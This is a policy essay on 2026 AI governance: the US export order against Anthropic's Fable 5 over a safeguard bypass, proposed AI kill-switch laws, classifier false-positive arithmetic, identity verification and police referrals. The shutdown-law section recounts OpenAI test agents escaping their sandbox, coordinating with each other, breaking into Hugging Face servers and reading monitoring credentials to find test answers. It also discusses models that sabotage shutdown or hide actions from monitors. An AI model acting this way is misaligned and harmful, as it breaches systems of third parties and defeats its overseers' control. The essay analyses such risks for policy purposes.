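Anthropic had very little notice. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of regarding Fable 5 as a security threat. Officials say they spent hours asking for cooperation, but even if so, the company went from a first warning to a legal ban within a day. As in the Bank Mellat case, a warning would not have defeated the order's purpose, because Anthropic could not move a model running on its own servers beyond the government's reach. It would have left the bypass open for longer, though, which is a real drawback if the bypass was as dangerous as officials believed.

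The government's explanations for the order were worse than the notice it gave. Lutnick told Anthropic that its models might reach Chinese or Russian military intelligence, but gave no details. Sacks told the public that the problem was the bypass. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported a third concern, which was that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that officials had approved for access to the earlier Mythos model. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

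Each of these concerns calls for a different remedy. A better classifier would address a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, but that bypass was no reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted partners, who already had a model with fewer safeguards. Doubts about the partners called for stricter vetting and were irrelevant to Fable 5. A company can't respond to an accusation without knowing what it is. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions another, single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised that allegation.

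Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He did not produce an evaluation, and Jassy had spoken with Bessent only the day before the letter.

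The order applied only to Anthropic. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether his department had tested every model against the same standard. The question was pointed because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a judge later used those words to describe this and other Pentagon measures against the company. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls.

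None of this proves retaliation, and there was a reasonable case for treating Anthropic differently. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so a weakness in its safeguards could matter more than the same weakness in a rival's. But the department neither gave this as its reason nor offered a comparison of the models to support it. As a result, nobody outside the government can tell whether the different treatment was justified or retaliatory.

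The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It cut off millions of people abroad who had no interest in hacking, but it did not cover American criminals, who could use the bypass just as easily. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable 5's software requests to a weaker model for a few days, which would have annoyed programmers without affecting lawyers, scientists and other users. According to public accounts, officials offered only two choices, fixing the bypass or withdrawing the model.

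Anthropic also had no practical way to appeal. The controls ran "until further notice". The company could apply for individual licences, but this was impractical for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Kessler said officials had not put the letter through the interdepartmental review that licence applications get, because the rules did not require it. The members of Congress asked what criteria would have to be met to restore access and who would decide.

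Export law makes it difficult to challenge such an order in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. Legion had to argue instead that the order went beyond what the law allows, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) describes. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed most of the reason for a ruling. In practice Anthropic's remedy was to negotiate, and it could send a co-founder and a team of engineers to deal with cabinet members, which a start-up in the same position could not have done.

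### The case for the order

The best defence of the order begins with how quickly officials acted, about a day after hearing of an apparent flaw in the safeguards of the most capable hacking model on sale. A mistaken order would deprive customers of a product for a while, but if the flaw was real, waiting might have let attackers use the model against hospitals or banks, and no later order could have undone that harm.

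The government also reversed itself within three weeks, which is quick for a security restriction, and it got stronger safeguards in the meantime. Besides the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, tell them promptly about serious bypasses and set aside computing power for government tests. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of reports from researchers. Some of this built on existing cooperation, but the order very probably hastened it.

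How much the public gained depends on the disputed facts. If Anthropic is right that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, the new classifier mostly blocks that work. Anthropic's promises are worth more, but it made them while its best models were offline or had only just returned, so they were hardly voluntary. The emergency action against Anthropic also became a standing threat to other companies. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned the House committee that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" against companies that skip the voluntary review in Trump's June executive order.

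Supporters can also point out that officials had no better law to use. Anthropic itself believes the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set by statute. Export law let Lutnick control foreigners' access, but it was not designed to impose a short pause on everyone or to set a deadline for repairing a safeguard. That limitation largely excuses the order's odd focus on nationality.

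Export law does not excuse Lutnick's silence about the evidence, because nothing in it prevented him from showing Anthropic the evidence in confidence, stating what would satisfy him or setting a date to reconsider. Anthropic did not finish and release a new classifier until the end of June, so a demand to fix the bypass in 90 minutes in effect required it to withdraw the model.

The need to act quickly justifies the first few days of the order much better than the rest. On the evening of June 12, officials had an alarming report and little time to check it. By the following week, they were meeting Anthropic's engineers almost daily and could have run Amazon's examples on other public models. If those models gave the same results, officials needed evidence that the bypass could do something worse to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for two more weeks.

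## What should an emergency shutdown law contain?

In July 2026, a month after the order against Anthropic, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol.

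The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on the hardest tasks reached the internet despite OpenAI's attempts to prevent it, left messages for one another, and broke into other companies' systems to search for the answers. Most of these agents already had the correct answer but kept going because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade it, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

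The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also got into four accounts on four other online services. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models, too, hacked real systems during testing.

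OpenAI switched the model off easily once it decided to, but it was slow to learn that it needed to. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May. In early July the security team dealt with an outage the agents had caused, and testing resumed without anyone in charge understanding what had happened. The agents were running code at Hugging Face by July 11, but OpenAI's alarm didn't go off until July 19, after Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself. OpenAI halted the tests, deactivated and encrypted the model, and delayed other training runs.

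A government order on July 20 would have required OpenAI to do what it was already doing. But this model was a prototype that nobody was paying for. A developer might hesitate much longer over its best-selling product, and an emergency law is mainly useful against a developer that hesitates or refuses.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) on July 23. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It would cover companies that run such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year, so the thresholds could stay current longer than fixed ones.

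The revenue test needs redrafting. If "technology" means a single model, the bill would not cover any new model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The sponsors presumably meant a company's AI business as a whole.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. This part of the bill would restrict liberty very little. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June, so companies that run their models on their own servers can probably comply already.

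The second part lets the homeland security secretary order a company to use these capabilities, but the secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. A covered incident is one in which a model has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage also counts.

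Only that last kind of incident has to involve harm. A programming agent that hides a skipped step from its monitor would qualify, even if the step was trivial. The secretary's response must be "proportionate", which limits what an order can demand but not whether the secretary can issue one. An official who wanted a pretext could probably find a covered incident at any large developer.

In another respect, the trigger is too narrow. Under the bill's text, the secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident has happened, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Evidence of a "credible risk" is relevant only to the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take. If intelligence officers learned on Monday that criminals would use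 a model to attack the power grid on Tuesday, the secretary could not order a shutdown.

The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face incident began in a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That is the sensible reading, but a law inspired partly by this incident should state explicitly that the exclusion ends when agents leave the test.

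A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum for a year is $7.3 billion, so a developer earning more than that from the model would lose less money by paying the penalty than by complying. The attorney general could also sue for a court order, which would be much harder to ignore.

The order has no expiry date. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, also with no deadline, and the bill does not require any public explanation.

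Its deadline for reporting incidents is strangely long for an emergency law. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident to the department, compared with 72 hours in New York. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, so a report could have arrived as late as August 3, almost two weeks after the company disclosed the incident publicly.

The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a mandatory shutdown capability. Voters could support that capability without supporting one cabinet member's power to order its use for an unlimited time. The bill will expire with this Congress in January, and the sponsors could fix it before reintroducing it.

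### Britain's last resort

British legislators tried to add a similar power to a bill on the security of essential computer networks. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have allowed regulations letting a cabinet minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Sobel, a Labour MP, had eleven co-sponsors, including two Conservatives.

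The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had suffered a security or operational failure, that AI had contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. This test would apply whether the AI was acting by itself or a criminal was directing it. That is an advantage over Lieu's bill, which mostly covers models that misbehave and gives less attention to human misuse.

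The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains a later version by Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, which would put duties on AI companies as well as data-centre operators. They would have to keep a secure line to the minister, rehearse a shutdown regularly and complete a review before restarting. Breaking these rules could lead to up to two years in prison. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both houses.

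The High Court could cancel or change the requirements and award compensation. But the draft lets the company apply to the court over later enforcement action, and it is unclear whether the company can also do so over the shutdown order itself. So a company that obeyed at once might have to rely on the ordinary procedure for challenging government decisions. The order has no fixed end date in this version either.

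The House of Commons had Sobel's clause before it on June 16 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026) but never voted on it. Members voted on three other amendments and passed the bill (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The government then opposed the Lords version. In September, the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the same models elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

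That objection holds for models in American data centres, and Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own. The objection is weaker when an AI agent malfunctions inside a British water company, because shutting that agent down would help the company's customers whatever happened in California. Clement-Jones had this sort of case in mind when he called the power a "vital safety net" for critical infrastructure, as quoted in TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

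The government instead proposed its own amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, who objects to how little scrutiny the amendment received, reports that officials could use it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise companies that refuse. After the Hugging Face incident, there is a good case for putting inspection first, because an inspector might have asked in June why agents were reaching the internet.

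### Could officials use the laws they already have?

Several older emergency laws are broad enough that a government in a hurry might try to use them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. A president could use it to cut off a developer's foreign customers or a Chinese developer's American business. But the threat has to come wholly or largely from abroad, so the act doesn't fit an American model running out of control in an American data centre. Congress also exempted "informational materials", and in 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. A chatbot company could argue that its chatbot's answers are exempt too.

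The Defense Production Act of 1950 is designed to make companies produce things. It lets the government have its orders filled first and direct scarce materials and facilities to national defence. In 2023, President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers to report on their largest models, but President Trump later revoked the order. An official might try to use the Act to shut down a model by requisitioning all of the developer's computers for government work, but a court would probably recognise the pretext.

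Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to an off switch. The president can close radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency, but can close wired communications, which include most of the internet, only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Even then, the section covers only communications, so the president could use it to cut a data centre's connections, but it would not clearly allow the president to stop a model running inside. Cutting the connections would have ended the July intrusion, but it would also have disconnected everything else that used the same lines.

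Governors have the widest powers on paper. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the disasters that can justify a state of emergency, and lets the governor commandeer private property if the state pays for it. But the governor would first have to find "extreme peril" to people or property, and the state cannot easily control a data centre in Texas.

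The table applies each law and proposal to the two incidents of 2026. It also includes three plans discussed earlier: the emergency orders in Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, the residual emergency authority that ARI would give the government alongside regular examinations, and the provisional orders Anthropic proposes, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

| Design | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
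|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Arguable; the agents had an unintended goal, but the incident began in a test | Probably not; researchers found the bypass, and no covered incident had occurred |
| UK amendment | No; the known damage was not catastrophic and the main model was not in public use | No; no network had been compromised |
| *FRONTIER Act* emergency order | Doubtful; officials would have to show an imminent catastrophe | Doubtful, for the same reason |
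| ARI's plan | Probably; it covers models in internal use | Probably; a dispute over a safeguard is enough for a pause |
| Anthropic's provisional orders | Only after a missed duty or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | The same |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | No; the threat was domestic | Possibly, for foreign users only |
| Defense Production Act | No | No |
| Section 706 | No; there was no war or threat of one | No |
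| California's emergency law | Very doubtful; the harm fell far short of extreme peril | No |

Lieu's office says its bill addresses the problems in both cases. On the present text it might have covered one of them.

### A better trigger

An emergency law should have allowed a shutdown order in the Hugging Face case while the agents were still active, even though nobody had died. A model that is breaking into other people's computers without its developer's approval is dangerous enough to justify one, and the victim has not consented. It should not matter that the developer was running a test, that the model was never for sale or that the damage was still below $100 million.

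The June case is harder because officials had a report of a weakness but no known victim. In such a case, the law should require evidence that severe harm is likely within days and that the model adds substantially to what attackers can do with other tools. An official could reasonably have believed on June 12 that both conditions were met, but that belief would have been hard to justify a week or so later, once there had been time to check the report.

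Vague triggers can also fail in court. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, fought COVID-19 partly under a 1945 law that allowed "reasonable" orders "necessary" to protect life and property, with no time limit. In October 2020 the state's supreme court struck the law down by four to three, because those two words did almost nothing to confine the governor's power. The phrase "another high-stakes context" makes Lieu's bill somewhat vague too. The Cato Institute's complaint that no statute confines officials to the riskier uses of AI would also apply to the bill.

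### Who decides, and for how long?

Courts can't hold a full hearing while an attack is under way, so an official must be able to act first. American surveillance law offers a workable model. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise national security wiretaps at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days and stop if the court refuses. Under a similar shutdown law, the secretary would sign the order, CAISI's testers would put their technical finding in writing, and the order would lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it, in a closed hearing if necessary.

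Making a shutdown order lapse automatically matters more than giving the company a right to appeal. Under Lieu's bill, a company has to find lawyers, petition the department that has just shut it down, and wait for judges who have no deadline to rule. If the order lapses by itself, the government has to act to keep it in force. This helps small developers with no access to the cabinet the most.

Experience in the pandemic supports short time limits on emergency powers. Pennsylvania's governor could declare a disaster for 90 days and renew it alone, until voters amended the state constitution in 2021 to end disaster declarations after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. California set no such limit, and its COVID emergency lasted almost three years. Federal emergencies can last even longer. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force decades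 after the hostage crisis ended, because each president can renew it every year and Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end it against a president's wishes. Scholars at the Cato Institute want emergencies to end unless Congress votes to continue them.

In "The Emergency Constitution" (2004), written in response to the September 11 attacks, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making emergency powers harder to extend over time. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for about two months, but the next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Ackerman argues that a majority will often go along with a popular president, so a lasting emergency should also need support from the president's opponents.

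A party with 56 of the 100 senators, for example, could pass the first extension in the Senate alone but would need four votes from other parties for the second and 24 for the fourth. The weakness is that 21 senators could block the fourth extension even if the emergency were real.

Ackerman designed his system, in which Congress must renew emergency powers every two months by a growing majority, for mass detentions after a terrorist attack. It also fits a general AI emergency that calls for an order covering every frontier model. It is too cumbersome for one company's product, because Congress should not have to vote every two months on whether a particular chatbot may reopen. A vote about one named company also invites the favouritism that the law should prevent. For a single model, the standard of proof could rise over time instead of the required majority. Reasonable grounds might be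 enough for the first week. For the next month, a judge could require the government to show that severe harm was more likely than not, and after that to show it by clear and convincing evidence. Officials should deal with longer-lasting dangers through their ordinary powers over testing and release, because those dangers are no longer emergencies.

The government should also pay compensation when a shutdown turns out to have been a mistake. Section 706 already provides for compensating the owners of closed facilities, and the British amendment would let a court award compensation. This might make officials hesitate when they should act, but the effect would be small if the money came from a central fund rather than their own department's budget.

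### When somebody uses the switch

Suddenly turning off a model that hospitals or electricity companies depend on is dangerous. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at ThoughtSpot, which sells data and AI software, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and that stopping them all to deal with one bad agent could do more damage than the agent. The executive has a commercial interest, but the argument is sound for a general shutdown. It is much weaker for an order aimed at a single model or account.

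Officials can compare the cost of an abrupt stop with the cost of waiting for customers to switch to a backup. They should stop the model at once if:

harm per hour × hours needed to switch over > extra damage from an abrupt stop

Suppose stopping a runaway model abruptly would cause $10 million of damage, while an orderly switch to an older model would cause $1 million but leave the runaway model running for six more hours. The abrupt stop causes $9 million more damage, so it is better only if the runaway model is doing more than $1.5 million of harm an hour. Officials will rarely know these figures during an emergency, but hospitals and utilities can make the switch faster by keeping a backup ready and practising with it beforehand. The British amendment's rehearsals would help them practise. In the United States, hospitals are unlikely to be included in rehearsals unless the law requires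 it, because Lieu's bill puts its duties on AI companies.

If officials could turn off a model remotely, a hacker who broke into their system could do the same, perhaps just before attacking the companies that used the model for defence. Lieu's bill avoids most of this risk by having the government send an order that the developer's own staff carry out. Someone could still forge an order, so staff need a way to confirm who sent it.

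The law should require a way of stopping a model that does not rely on any computer the model can use, by cutting the power if necessary, because the model could otherwise access the shutdown system. In July the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the secrets they read included credentials for the company's security monitoring. They could have reached a shutdown system on the same network. The British bill was criticised in written evidence to the UK Parliament for not requiring the technical ability to shut down compromised AI systems.

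Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. Programs an agent has planted on somebody else's server can keep running, and stolen passwords keep working until their owners change them. A useful order would make the developer warn every known victim within hours and preserve its records. Lieu's bill requires the developer to preserve records, but its warnings go to the model's operators and users. Hugging Face was neither in this case, so the bill would not have guaranteed it a warning.

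A government can order a developer to shut down a model on its servers, but the order can't reach copies that a foreign intelligence service has stolen or that thousands of people have downloaded. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Slashdot, thinks a British shutdown switch would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States. An American switch would have the same weakness against systems built in China.

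Some of the model copies that a shutdown order cannot reach are useful for defense. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to contain the July intrusion and work out what had happened. If an emergency order had suspended every model with advanced hacking skills that week, and Hugging Face had obeyed, it would have lost some of its best defensive tools while the intruding agents were still inside its servers.

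## How closely must users be identified and monitored?

A shutdown order takes a model away from defenders as well as attackers. To block only the attackers, a developer has to tell the two apart, and the wording of a request often doesn't help. A website's owner and a thief can both ask a model to find weak points in the same login page.

None of the American state laws on frontier AI requires people to show identification before using a chatbot. Safety rules affect users indirectly, by making developers account for the risk that some customers pose. A developer can remove a dangerous ability for everyone, or keep it and identify the users who want it. Removing hacking skills altogether would also deny them to people who repair software, so Anthropic and OpenAI offer these skills to vetted users.

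Each check tends to lead to another. Software that screens requests makes mistakes, so an AI company stores conversations for its staff to examine. If they confirm a problem, they ban the account. A ban achieves little unless the company can recognise the same person under a new name. The company may then warn other developers or call the police.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, which can stop the main model from answering. Even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of the requests it blocks if malicious ones are rare. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 990 malicious requests and about 100,000 legitimate ones.

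malicious requests blocked = 99% × 1,000 = 990

harmless requests blocked = 1% × 9,999,000 = 99,990

Only about 1% of the blocks are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same catch rate, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

The ten malicious requests that get through also matter, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. This is a good reason to monitor accounts over time as well as screen single requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards that consider several conversations together, with wider monitoring of users the company considers high-risk.

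Having people review the flagged requests would remove many of the mistakes. If reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless requests and recognised 95% of the malicious ones, about 940 malicious requests and 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be right. But at five minutes per request, the review would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and they would spend nearly all that time reading the conversations of people who had done nothing wrong.

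The consequences of a flag should therefore depend on how likely it is to be correct. Sending a programmer's request to a slightly weaker model does little harm if the flag is wrong. A single automated flag is not enough evidence to ban a user, let alone involve the police.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also deliberately block some requests that the company knows are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only this margin and gain nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it considers the bypasses reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, to be minor ones that reached only the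 margin.

Better engineering could shrink the margin, but developers have a reason to keep one as long as classifiers can be tricked. The margin disrupts programmers' work when ordinary debugging resembles an attack. It disrupts security researchers more, because much of their legitimate work falls in the ambiguous category. Anthropic's launch figure, that safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, is an average over all users, so the rate among security researchers could be much higher.

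OpenAI expected the safeguards on its Astra model to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. They could interrupt work that had no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent ran for a long time. OpenAI places stricter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk, but it did not explain in its announcement how it identifies those accounts or how their owners could contest the decision.

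In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not publish how often the models refused harmless requests. Without that figure, nobody can judge the size of Astra's safety advantage, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the jailbreak tests.

### Trusted access

Both companies relax some of these blocks for security professionals who prove who they are. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic, which gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview. By June, verified users could get GPT-5.5 with fewer interruptions for work such as malware analysis, while those using a separate model for authorised attacks needed stronger verification. OpenAI also considers whether an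 applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, a criterion that probably favours well-known firms over newcomers.

Anthropic has since opened its own programme much more widely. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations with a paid account | Identity or business verification; a description of the work | Two days |
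| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of expertise; staff background checks | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | None |

These checks can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. In an email about the programme, Anthropic (2026) explained that it would still refuse to help approved users with work such as ransomware development, and it offered a form for reporting mistaken blocks.

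An applicant whom Anthropic turns down can try again after seven days. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An October version of the programme's rules lists reasons for refusal, including an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable security concerns, but an honest researcher could be refused because of local laws they cannot change.

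People who verify as individuals need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on the images or share them for marketing, but it will disclose them when the law requires. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April that some users feared their data would be used in other ways.

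A breach is probably the more immediate danger. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers who attacked one of its contractors might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users. Passport checks would also make it easier for a government to order Anthropic to shut out only foreigners. The company had no way of doing that in June.

### How long do the companies keep conversations?

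When business users delete a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. But if its automated systems flag a conversation as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If those systems made mistakes at the rate in the example above, most of the conversations kept for these longer periods would be harmless.

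Some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic stored nothing. According to Forrester, Anthropic overrode those agreements when it launched Fable 5 in June and kept all traffic for 30 days. It logged each time staff viewed the data and did not train on it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company dropped the requirement in September after businesses complained that they could not use its best models with sensitive information.

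Anthropic's replacement keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and gave eligible customers zero retention until it was ready. Ordinary subscribers have no equivalent. Anthropic explained that the June rule changed nothing for them because the company already kept their conversations.

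One reason to treat businesses and individuals differently is that a bank is easier to hold to account than an anonymous subscriber, who could delete the evidence of an attack. But that doesn't justify keeping an individual's conversation for two years after a reviewer has found it harmless. Businesses got better privacy largely because they could take their money elsewhere.

Anthropic's proposals to governments would spread this information further. Anthropic wants governments to encourage short-term retention, so that a threat-intelligence unit can combine developers' records of abuse with government reports. It also wants legal protection for companies that share such information. Sharing would help because a criminal banned by one developer can move to another. But if one company banned an innocent user by mistake, all the others could ban that user too.

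To limit this danger, a 2015 American law on sharing information about cyber threats required companies to remove personal details they knew were unrelated to the threat. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, still opposed the law, partly because it gave companies broad immunity from lawsuits. AI developers could share most of the useful information, such as the wording of a jailbreak or the addresses of an attacker's servers, without naming anyone.

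### When do companies call the police?

Police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government in a letter that staff had reviewed the account but had not found the "credible and imminent planning" they required before calling the police. After the ban, the suspect used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public.

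Whistleblowers alleged that senior managers had overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility*. OpenAI has since relaxed its reporting criteria, so a user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account today. The old threshold looks too high in hindsight, but nobody knows how many other people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

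Under OpenAI's current procedure, described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and a smaller number of cases go to a fuller investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

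OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Government requests for the content of users' conversations offer a partial one. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 such requests in the first half of the year, up from the 75 that OpenAI reported for the previous six months. One request can cover several accounts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, OpenAI now appears to volunteer information about users to the police more often than governments ask it for conversations.

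Anthropic reports users to the police too. In September 2026 a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's reviewers told the police, who arrested her. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* notes that she described the conversation as a diary. Florida's law on threats covers those sent in a way that lets another person view them, so her lawyers could argue that she never expected anyone to read hers. A man whom OpenAI reported for writing about killing his former girlfriend pleaded guilty under the same law and received eight years' probation. When a user threatened Dario Amodei in a Claude conversation, Anthropic notified the police, who made no arrest.

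Anthropic has a looser standard for contacting the police than for answering police requests. When officials ask for data without a warrant or other legal process, Anthropic provides it only if it believes there is an emergency involving imminent physical harm or death. But its privacy policy, quoted by Tom's Hardware, also lets it share data on its own initiative if it sincerely and reasonably thinks this is needed to stop someone being seriously harmed or property being seriously damaged. Its transparency report for late 2025 lists no emergency requests from police, but does not count the reports that Anthropic made on its own initiative.

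A 1986 federal law, the Stored Communications Act, limits when many online services may voluntarily give the government the contents of users' messages. Its emergency exception covers danger of death or serious injury, but not damage to property. It is unclear whether the law applies to chatbots. Congress should settle this, because users' privacy now depends mostly on policies that companies can rewrite.

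### What does the Fourth Amendment protect?

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not bind private companies, so Anthropic's staff can read a conversation without a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, it also gives people little protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. Taken literally, the doctrine would apply to everything people type into a chatbot.

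In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. The police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-location records from a phone company without a warrant. The court ruled five to four that the police needed a warrant, because the records revealed so much about the suspect's life and a phone produces them automatically. Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than location records, but people choose what to type. The court has not decided which fact matters more.

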